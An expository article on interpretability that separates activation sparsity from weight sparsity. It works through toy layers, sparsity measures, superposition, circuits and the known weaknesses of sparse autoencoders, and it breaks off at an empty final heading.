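# Activation sparsity and weight sparsity as separate routes to interpretable neural networks

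## What it means for activations or weights to be sparse

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Its weights are the strengths of the connections between units. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the units' outputs, which change with the input. A list or table of numbers is sparse when most of its entries are zero, so a network can be sparse in its weights, its activations, both or neither. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have pursued both kinds of sparsity, reasoning that fewer nonzero numbers leave less to explain.

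Both kinds of sparsity have a counterpart in the brain. *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One* (Hunter, Spracklen and Ahmad, 2021) cites findings that fewer than 2% of neurons in the neocortex fire for any given input, and that the density of local connections there is often below 5%. Research on artificial networks has mostly studied one kind at a time, and each line of work tends to call its own kind simply "sparsity". *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019), for example, uses the word to mean only that some of the model's parameters are exactly zero. *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021), distinguishes "model" sparsity, whose pattern of zeros is the same on every run of the network, from "ephemeral" sparsity, which arises separately for each example.

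### Two places for zeros in one layer

A single layer, h = ReLU(Wx + b), shows the difference between weight sparsity and activation sparsity. Here x is the list of inputs, W is a matrix of weights with one row per neuron, and b is a list of constants. Each neuron multiplies every input by the matching weight in its row, then adds up the products and its constant. ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, and the resulting list, h, contains the activations. Weight sparsity is a property of W alone, while activation sparsity is a property of h and so also depends on x.

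Layers A and B each have four inputs and four neurons, with b = 0 and x = (1,1,1,1). In layer A, the rows of W are (1,1,1,1), (1,−1,1,−1), (1,1,−1,−1) and (1,−1,−1,1). Neuron 1 computes 1+1+1+1 = 4. In each of the other neurons, two inputs cancel the other two, so h = (4,0,0,0). In layer B, W is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each neuron copies one input and h = (1,1,1,1). The table gives the L0 (the number of nonzero entries) of each layer's weights, then of its activations on two different inputs.

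| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| L0 of the weights | 16 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| L0 of the activations on (1,1,1,1) | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| L0 of the activations on (1,0,0,0) | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

On (1,1,1,1), the layer with dense weights has sparse activations and the layer with sparse weights has dense activations, so neither kind of sparsity implies the other. In the last row, where the input is (1,0,0,0), the weights are the same, but now the layer with sparse weights has the sparse activations and the other layer has the dense ones. A single input therefore establishes little about how sparse a layer's activations are in general.

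Activation sparsity also reduces the number of neurons a reader has to account for on a given input, while weight sparsity reduces the number of connections to trace into each neuron. For (1,1,1,1), layer A has only one active neuron. Explaining why it outputs 4 still takes all four inputs, and explaining why each of the other three neurons outputs 0 means following a cancellation among four nonzero weights. Layer B has four active neurons to account for, but each depends on only one input.

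Sparsity also reduces the work a computer has to do. A multiplication contributes to the result only if both the weight and the activation are nonzero, so if one weight in ten and one activation in ten are nonzero, about one product in a hundred remains, as Hunter and colleagues point out. They also note that engineers can locate the nonzero weights once, in advance, whereas the hardware has to find the active neurons again for every input. Similarly, a person reading the network can use one wiring diagram of layer B for all inputs but needs a new list of layer A's active neurons for each input.

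Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, class mixture-of-experts models as weight-dense because almost all of their weights are nonzero. These models are easily mistaken for weight-sparse ones because they divide their layers into blocks called experts and run only a few of them on each token (a word or piece of a word). Laguna-XS.2, one of the models examined in *Aurora* (2026), has 33.4 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. The input determines which weights are used, and no connection is permanently absent.

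### Measuring activation sparsity

Some operations produce exact zeros. ReLU does so whenever a neuron's total is negative, and TopK, also known as k-winners, keeps the K largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) calls this sparsity inherent and contrasts it with sparsity that a designer induces, for example by adding an L1 penalty to the training objective. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute activations and pushes small ones towards zero. Inducing sparsity can lower L0 substantially. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 1.5 billion parameters with 5,632 ReLU neurons in each feed-forward layer. An average token activated 911 of these neurons without a penalty and fewer than 30 with a mild L1 penalty. The token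 that activated the most neurons in a layer often activated more than ten times the mean number.

Counting exact zeros stops working when there is a little noise. If layer A's output were (4, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) instead of (4,0,0,0), its L0 would jump from 1 to 4 despite almost no change in the values. For this reason, Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, consider L0 wholly unsuitable for noisy data. One alternative is to count only the values above some threshold, but the result then depends on the threshold. Another is kurtosis, which measures how much a few large entries dominate the list. Hurley and Rickard's version divides the sum of the fourth powers by the square of the sum of squares. It equals 1 for (4,0,0,0) and 1/4 for (1,1,1,1), and it stays above 0.999 for the noisy list.

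Gao and colleagues use kurtosis to measure sparsity in a transformer's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, because the vector's entries are rarely exactly zero. But in the form above, writing every entry of a list twice halves the kurtosis, even though the balance between large and small entries stays the same, so kurtosis values cannot be compared directly between layers of different widths. Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen sparsity measures against six criteria, and only the Gini index, which is also used to measure income inequality, met all six.

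Measuring sparsity also requires choosing which activations to put in the list. In a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, each row shows how many neurons respond to one input, which neuroscientists call population sparseness. Each column shows how many inputs one neuron responds to, which they call lifetime sparseness. The same formula can measure both, as in *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, a study of responses to images. The average fraction of active entries is the same across rows as across columns because both averages cover the same table, but the activity can be spread differently across neurons than across inputs.

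When layer A receives the inputs (1,1,1,1), (2,2,2,2) and (3,3,3,3), one neuron in four fires each time, and it is always neuron 1. When the inputs are instead the four rows of its weight matrix, one neuron again fires each time, but it is a different one for each input. Sparsity per input is the same in both cases, but knowing which neuron fired gives information about the input only in the second.

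TopK fixes how many neurons are active for each input but not how often each neuron is active, so a few neurons can be selected nearly every time. *How Can We Be So Dense?* (Ahmad and Scheinkman, 2019) addresses this by tracking each neuron's "duty cycle", a running average of how often it has been selected. Before selecting the K neurons, the method multiplies each neuron's value by a factor that grows as its duty cycle falls below a target, which gives rarely selected neurons a better chance. The selected neurons then pass on their original values, without the factor.

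### Rarely active neurons and dead ones

A neuron that fires on one input in a million may be an excellent detector of something rare, but in a finite sample it can look the same as a dead neuron, which never fires on any input. For example, neurons 2, 3 and 4 of layer A never fire on the three constant inputs above, but (1,−1,1,−1) would activate neuron 2.

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) found that in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT language model, more than 70% of neurons were "dead", meaning they never activated on a varied collection of over 20 million tokens. The paper acknowledges that some of these neurons may respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in the collection. Evidence from another model makes that explanation less likely for most dead neurons. *Aurora* tested the open-weight model Rnj-1 on four datasets covering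 code, mathematics and ordinary text, and over 99% of the neurons it identified as dead were dead on all four. Neurons that detect a rare topic in code or mathematics should have been active on some datasets and dead on others.

Whether a unit counts as dead also depends on how long it is observed. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a unit as dead if its largest absolute activation stays at or below a small threshold for 10,000 training steps, or ten to fifty million tokens. The paper warns that counts from a single batch are noisy because rare features often appear dead in them. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) points out that even a truly silent neuron can become active again during training without any change to its own weights, because changes in earlier parts of the network alter its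 inputs.

Dead neurons also lower a layer's L0 without making the layer easier to interpret. If 90 of a layer's 100 neurons are dead and the other ten fire on every input, its L0 is always 10. A layer of 100 neurons that each fire on a different tenth of the inputs can have the same L0, but which neurons fire is far more informative about the input.

### Features, superposition and rarity in the data

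Interpretability researchers are less interested in neurons than in features, the properties of the input that a model represents, such as "inside a quoted string". The term has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and treated a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. In practice, many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A neuron that responds to only one feature is monosemantic.

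Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. According to this hypothesis, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by assigning them overlapping directions in activation space. The smallest example stores two features in one number, h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, as long as they are not both present. If both equal 1, then h = 0 and both are lost. How much this matters depends on how often both are present. If each feature is present on one input in a hundred, independently of the other, both are present on one input in ten thousand. As the two features become rarer, the ReLU read-out recovers almost all of the variance in each, while any purely linear read-out leaves at least half of it unexplained (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

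Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. In the artificial data, each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. When every feature was always present (S = 0), the network stored the two most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. At S = 0.8 it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at S = 0.9 it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlap between directions does harm mainly when several features are present at once, and the ReLU can filter out much of the small error that a single feature causes. Two or more features occur together on about 26% of inputs at S = 0.8, but on only 8% at S = 0.9. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far results from such small models carry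 over to real networks.

In this experiment, "sparsity" refers to the data. S measures how rarely a feature occurs in the inputs, regardless of which network receives them. This differs from activation sparsity, and sparse data can produce dense activations. When only one of the five features is present in the pentagon network, its direction will usually make both compressed numbers nonzero, so the activations are fully dense. On the superposition account, rare features are part of the reason neurons are hard to read, because their rarity makes the interference from packing them together tolerable. Activation sparsity is a proposed remedy. For instance, a sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's dense activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that the entries will match the rare features.

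Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. Shi and colleagues note that rotating the feature directions away from the neurons is enough to produce them. In layer A, for example, if the four entries of x are separate features, neuron 1 fires for any of them and is polysemantic, yet before the ReLU the feature directions are all at right angles, so they don't overlap. If the features are instead the four patterns in the rows of W, every neuron in layer A is monosemantic, even though the weights are the same.

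### Circuits and Gao's three kinds of sparsity

A circuit is a set of units and connections that together produce some behaviour. *Finding transformer circuits with edge pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) describes it as "a sparse computational subgraph" of the model. This is another sense of "sparse", in which the circuit is a small part of a network that may otherwise be entirely dense. Gao and colleagues measure a circuit's size by counting its nodes and edges. In an MLP layer, which contains the transformer's neurons, each node is either a single neuron or a point where a neuron reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream, and each edge is one nonzero weight. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

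Leo Gao, lead author of that OpenAI work, defined the terms in a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. He uses activation sparsity to mean that every feature activates only occasionally, circuit sparsity to mean that most features have no connection to most other features, and weight sparsity to mean that most of the weights are zero. His definition of activation sparsity describes a feature across many inputs, which is a column in the table of inputs and neurons, whereas L0 per input describes a row.

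Gao then states that weight sparsity implies circuit sparsity, provided that the model's neurons and residual channels are taken as its features. Layers A and B show why he needs this condition. Suppose the input features are the four patterns (1,1,1,1), (1,−1,1,−1), (1,1,−1,−1) and (1,−1,−1,1), and the output features are the neurons. In layer A, each pattern drives exactly one neuron, so only 4 of the 16 possible connections between features exist, even though all 16 weights are nonzero. In layer B, each pattern reaches all four neurons before the ReLU, so all 16 connections exist, even though 12 of the weights are zero.

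Treating residual channels as features would be arbitrary in a dense transformer. As Elhage and colleagues explain for word embeddings, one can transform such a space at random and undo the transformation in the weights that follow, which gives an identical model with completely different axes. Sparse weights remove most of that freedom, because mixing the channels would replace zeros with nonzero weights. This distinguishes the individual channels from other directions in the space, but it does not guarantee that each will carry one recognisable feature.

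Researchers can also seek circuit sparsity without a weight-sparse model. Gao mentions Jacobian sparse autoencoders, which train dictionaries so that few features in one place affect any given feature in another. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes a related method in which each learned unit receives contributions from only a few earlier ones. Both methods have to establish which connections between learned features matter, using quantities such as virtual weights, which measure the direct linear effect of one feature on a later one. According to Gao, the advantage of zeroing the weights themselves is that the interactions are definitely sparse and none is a by-product of features sharing directions. However, such models take a great deal of compute to train. His condition has also been only partly met so far, because in the weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues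 trained, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

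## Sparse autoencoders: sparse features read out of a dense model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) adds activation sparsity to a network that has already been trained. Researchers run the network, usually a dense language model, on a large amount of text and record its activations at one point, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. They then train the SAE to reconstruct each recorded activation vector from a few entries in a learned dictionary, leaving the language model's weights unchanged. The training objective measures how accurate the reconstruction is and how few entries it uses, but not whether those entries match the model's features.

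### Sparse coding and the choice of axes

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces SAEs directly to decades of research on sparse coding, including work by Bruno Olshausen and David Field (1996). Olshausen and Field wanted to explain why neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at particular positions and angles. They trained a dictionary on small patches of natural photographs so that a weighted sum of a few entries would reproduce each patch. Most entries came to look like short edges, each with its own position and angle.

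In sparse coding, x is the list of numbers to reconstruct, D is a matrix whose columns are the dictionary entries, and z is a list with one coefficient per column. The aim is to make Dz close to x while keeping most of z at zero. Penalising the L0 of z directly is awkward because a count changes in jumps, which gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. The usual substitute is the L1 penalty, so the method minimises

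‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and λ sets how much error is worth accepting for a smaller sum. The columns of D need a fixed length. Otherwise, doubling every column and halving every coefficient would leave Dz unchanged and halve the penalty.

Reconstruction error alone cannot select a dictionary. Suppose that every data point in a two-dimensional space lies on the horizontal or vertical axis. With the dictionary columns (1,0) and (0,1), the point (3,0) has the coefficients z = (3,0), of which one is nonzero, and its L1 is 3. Rotating both columns by 45 degrees gives (1,1)/√2 and (1,−1)/√2. These also reproduce the point exactly, but z becomes (3/√2, 3/√2), which has two nonzero coefficients and an L1 of 3√2, or about 4.24. For every data point except the origin, this rotation doubles L0 and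 multiplies L1 by √2. A rotation by any angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees multiplies L1 by cos θ + sin θ, which equals 1 only when the columns lie along the axes. A penalty on the sum of squared coefficients would not distinguish the two dictionaries, because the sum for (3,0) is 9 with both.

This argument depends on how the data are distributed. If the points formed a round cloud, every rotation would have the same average L1, so the penalty would not favor any particular set of axes. The argument also fails when both features often occur together. The point (1,1) has an L1 of 2 with columns along the lines, but only √2 with a column on the diagonal. If a share q of the points sit at (1,1) and the rest at (1,0) or (0,1), the average L1 is 1 + q for the original columns and √2 for the rotated ones. Once q exceeds about 41%, the rotated dictionary has the lower penalty, even though neither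 of its columns matches a feature.

### The encoder, the decoder and TopK

Sparse coding has to solve a new minimisation problem for every x. An SAE replaces that search with an encoder, which computes the coefficients in one step, and a decoder, which reconstructs the activations:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts both matrices and both lists of constants to minimise the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The columns of W_dec take the place of D. Many researchers call the entries of z "latents" and keep "feature" for what the model represents, because a latent may not match any feature. One argument for such a simple encoder, described by Shi and colleagues, is that the model being studied may itself be unable to use information that takes an iterative search to read out. The argument's proponents did not test it.

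In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. In these SAEs, x has 2,304 entries and z has 73,728. In the main comparisons, an average of 160 latents are nonzero for each token, or about one in 460. This L0 counts only activations, and the SAE's two weight matrices are dense, with about 170 million weights each.

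The L1 penalty makes latents underestimate the features they represent. If a feature is present with strength a and one latent represents it perfectly, the objective for that latent is (a − z)² + λz. The minimum is at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is smaller than λ/2, in which case the latent misses the feature altogether. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey's k-sparse autoencoders (2013) avoid this by using z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc), which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. TopK doesn't penalize the size of the values it keeps, and the designer chooses L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it.

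*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a 2024 OpenAI paper led by Leo Gao, applied TopK to language models and trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. According to Shi and colleagues, up to 90% of latents in very large SAEs die, meaning they stop activating, without countermeasures. The OpenAI team reduced this to 7% by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and training dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. BatchTopK, a later variant, applies TopK's limit on active latents to a whole batch, so one token can use more latents than another. JumpReLU instead gives each latent its own learned threshold.

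### The founding evidence

Two papers from 2023 established SAEs as a tool for language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs on small models from the Pythia family. To score a latent, they showed one language model text that activated it and asked for a description, then had another model use the description to predict the latent's activations on further text. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. On average, SAE latents scored higher than individual residual channels, random directions, and directions from principal and independent component analysis.

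In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They decomposed the neurons' activations into 4,096 latents, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. One author then rated latents and neurons on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about a typical neuron.

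Anthropic later trained SAEs with up to 33.5 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Holding chosen latents at high values changed the model's output in ways that matched the latents' descriptions, though Shi and colleagues point out that the published examples were selected because they worked.

These results are good evidence that latents are easier to describe than neurons, but weaker evidence that the latents are the model's own features, because nobody had an independent list of those features to check against. Later researchers have looked for such a list in artificial data, models of board games, and a language model trained to have readable neurons.

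### Choosing the wrong L0

Researchers have usually compared SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, assuming that a lower error at the same L0 means a better SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this assumption on artificial activations built from 50 known features. The features' directions were at right angles, so there was no superposition. An average of 11 features were present at a time, and their occurrences were correlated, as they are in language. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all the features, but in one with an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features.

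The mixed latents nevertheless gave the better reconstruction, with a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for an SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the correct directions and also limited to an L0 of 5. A simplified case shows why. Suppose feature B, with strength 1, is present on half of the inputs that contain feature A, and only one latent may fire. If that latent's column contains A alone, missing B gives an average squared error of 1/2. If the column also includes half of B's direction, the error is (1/2)² = 1/4 whether or not B is present, so keeping the features separate gives the larger average error.

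Negative correlations between features do similar damage. In a smaller experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8 when the true value was 2. Training moved it away from that solution, and its latents acquired negative amounts of a feature that rarely occurred with the features they represented. They suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Raising L0 later in training did not fully repair the damage. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the right ones.

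The true L0 is unknown for real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and used over 100 classification tasks to test how well a few latents could identify known concepts. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200 in both models, whereas many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. The peak does not prove that about 200 features are present on a typical token. At an L0 of 750, some Gemma latents seemed to have become cleaner while others had started to mix features, so a single setting may be too low for some latents and too high for others. The best L0 also depends on the task. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested whether latents can detect a word's first letter and found the cleanest latents at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second.

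### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* also describes a failure caused by the sparsity penalty itself. It arises when one feature implies another, as "the word is *short*" implies "the word starts with S". An SAE could use one latent for each feature, and both would fire on *short*. But it can reconstruct the activation equally well with one fewer active latent if the "short" latent's decoder column contains both directions and the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on that word. The general feature has then been absorbed into the specific one.

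Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in an artificial setting where a general feature was present on 25% of inputs and a specific one on 5%, always alongside the general one. If every feature has strength 1, separate latents for the two have an average L1 norm of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. With absorption, the general latent fires on only 20% of inputs, and a single latent represents both features on the other 5%. That latent's decoder column has length 1 and points halfway between the two feature directions, so it fires with strength √2. The average L1 norm falls to about 0.27. The trained SAE learned the absorbed version, although it had enough latents for all the features and the feature directions were orthogonal. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them all.

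In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 appeared to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a score of 1 would mean no missed cases or false alarms). But it did not fire on *short*, where latent 1085 fired instead. Latent 1085 pointed only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting latent 1085 to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from latent 1085, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

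A latent's failure to activate is therefore poor evidence that its feature is absent. This matters most to anyone hoping to use latents to detect something like deception. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Shi and colleagues report that average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose as dictionaries grew larger and activations sparser. They caution that these rates depend on hand-set thresholds and cover only the first-letter task.

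The Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption by training nested dictionaries, so that the first few latents must reconstruct the activations without the more specialised ones. On Gemma-2-2B, it cut first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 but explained two percentage points less of the variance in the activations.

Larger dictionaries can also split a feature between several latents. One SAE had separate latents for words starting with uppercase L and lowercase l, a split that is still easy to interpret. But splitting can happen even when the data has no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation for data made up of two round clusters in 100 dimensions, where a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents scored better on the combined objective than the best dictionary with two latents.

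### Comparisons with random baselines

If latents match real features, an SAE with learned directions should clearly beat one with random directions. Korznikov and colleagues tested this, but first they checked several SAE designs on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features present on average, and gave each SAE the same number of latents and the same L0 as the data. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Yet BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common.

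For the comparison on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained three versions of SAEs, each with one part restricted. In the first, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In the second, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. The table gives average scores over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160. Probing measures how accurately one latent, or five together, can identify a concept, and guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering related ones, for example making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

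| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the two baseline scores come from different baselines. The fixed random decoder comes close to the trained SAE on single-latent probing but does much worse on editing, while the decoder kept near its random start does the reverse. Across all the models and layers tested, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Automated interpretability tests whether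 a language model can predict from a description when a latent fires. The summary gives scores of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs on this test, but with the fixed random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. The best fixed decoder used random directions drawn to match the statistics of real activations. In the decoder kept near its random start, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to the start. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so this limit leaves considerable room for learning. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowers the maximum from 0.6 to about 0.31, but the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681. A good editing score therefore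 requires very little alignment with real features, which supports the paper's criticism of the metric even if the baseline is not truly random.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) supports that reading. Chanin repeatedly scored the same SAE and calculated that scores from two single runs of the one-latent probing test must differ by at least 0.035 to be reliably distinguishable. The gap between 0.721 and 0.692 is smaller, although averaging over three runs makes it somewhat more informative. On artificial data, probing accuracy could exceed 0.99 while the average similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two other widely used scores got worse as SAEs trained for longer, and Chanin recommends abandoning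 them.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE, training SAEs on transformers with random weights. Automated scoring rated the resulting latents about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, SAE researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks accepted the result but attributed part of it to the automated scoring method. The commenter was not surprised that SAEs should learn features of the data rather than of the model. Even a random transformer's activations reflect which words are in the text it receives.

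Tests with a known answer distinguish trained models and SAEs from random ones more clearly. Shi and colleagues describe work by Karvonen and others on a transformer trained on records of chess games, where the features to look for include the positions of the pieces. When the most precise latents were used to reconstruct the board, the best SAEs scored 0.85, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on a random transformer. On a stricter measure of how well single latents identified each property of the board, the scores were 0.48 and 0.11. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained with the right answers, scored 0.98 on both measures, so the SAEs had found real features but missed or only partly captured many others. Shi and colleagues also report that, in a separate test on GPT-2 small, SAEs with fixed random decoders were markedly worse than trained ones at controlling how the model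 completes a sentence about two named people.

### The missing connections

Even a perfect dictionary would show only which features are present at one point in the model, not how they produce the features at the next point. If two layers each have an SAE with an L0 of 160, a single input involves 25,600 pairs of active latents in which the earlier one might affect the later one. Across all inputs, two dictionaries of 73,728 latents each contain about 5.4 billion possible pairs. The standard SAE objective has no term for how many of those pairs are connected. That number depends on the language model's weights, which remain dense, and on the directions the two SAEs learn.

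## Neurons that are mostly silent without being trained to be

Many transformers already have sparse activations without an added SAE. When the neurons use ReLU, ordinary training leaves most of them at exactly zero on any given token, although nothing in the training objective rewards zeros. Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, measured this in T5-Base, a language model, and ViT-B/16, an image classifier, which both have 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. On average, 3.0% of the neurons were nonzero in T5 (about 92 per layer) and 6.3% in ViT (about 194 per layer). Li and colleagues replaced ViT's usual smooth activation function with ReLU so that there would be zeros to count, which lowered the model's accuracy only from 47.78% to 47.58%.

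Before training, about half the neurons are active, because random weights produce positive and negative totals equally often. In T5, the share of active neurons fell early in training and then stayed low. Dead neurons do not account for the fall, because every neuron in the first layer fired at least once in a sample of 409,600 tokens. Still, 93.5% of them fired on fewer than a tenth of the tokens. The other layers behaved similarly. Natural sparsity varies between models. The language models that Cetin and colleagues trained without a penalty activated about 16% of their neurons on an average token.

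Larger models had a smaller share of active neurons. Li and colleagues trained versions of T5 with different depths. In the 32-layer version, many middle layers had less than 1% of their neurons active, while no layer in the shallower versions fell that low. Widening the layers also lowered the percentage of active neurons but raised their number. For example, if a layer goes from 1,000 neurons with 5% active to 4,000 with 3% active, the number of active neurons rises from 50 to 120.

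### Sparsity without anything to detect

A neuron that is usually silent does not necessarily detect something rare. Li and colleagues found that ViT's activations were sparse even when the training data had no meaningful patterns to detect. They first trained it on photographs with random labels, which carried no information about the pictures, and then replaced the photographs with random pixels. In both experiments, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active.

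A network can still memorise a fixed collection of random images, so a third experiment paired random images with random labels and never repeated an image. This left no relation between image and label to learn or memorise. In the middle layers, 10% to 20% of neurons were active, which is more than with real photographs but still far below the 50% in an untrained network.

Sparse activations are therefore not evidence that the active neurons represent anything. That evidence has to come from what the neurons respond to and what effect they have. The experiments do not show that neurons in a model trained on real text are meaningless, and the data did affect which layers were sparsest.

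Li and colleagues suggest that the early steps of training push activations down whatever the data. Suppose a network's output is f = Σ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and vⱼ is its list of output weights. If the target is y and the error is ½‖f − y‖², then the slope of the error with respect to an active neuron i is

vᵢ · (f − y) = aᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(vᵢ · vⱼ) − vᵢ · y

At the start of training, the output weights are random, have mean zero and are independent of each other and of the target. The second and third terms therefore average zero, while the first is always positive. Lowering the neuron's activation reduces the error on average, because the neuron's contribution is still mostly noise. Li and colleagues proved a matching result for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models. The argument explains why activations start to fall, but it can't predict the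 level they settle at because it no longer applies once training has adjusted the output weights to the targets.

### Few neurons per token, many per text

Even when only a few neurons fire on each token, many different neurons can fire across a longer sample, which leaves many to explain. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* showed this in a six-layer language model with 32,768 neurons per layer. The table gives the share of neurons that fired at least once in samples of increasing length.

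| Sample | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| One token (average) | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| A sequence of 512 tokens | 12.2% | 58.0% |
| A batch of 8,192 tokens | 13.3% | 95.6% |

The last layer is sparser than the first on a single token, with about 980 active neurons, but over the batch it uses more than 31,000, compared with about 4,400 in the first layer. Explaining one token would therefore involve fewer neurons in the last layer, but cataloguing what the neurons do would involve about seven times as many. Neurons in the last layer are also more specific. Among those that fired in a sequence, the median neuron fired on 0.6% of the tokens, or about three, in the last layer and on 13.5% in the first.

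After 50,000 of a million training steps, the researchers fixed at zero every neuron that had been silent throughout one batch, about 30% of the total, with no measurable effect on accuracy for the rest of training. Fixing a random 30% at zero instead made performance collapse. However, a new model whose layers had only as many neurons as the old ones had used performed worse, and training again left a similar share of each layer unused, so the silent share did not show how many neurons the model needed.

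### Sparsity without exact zeros

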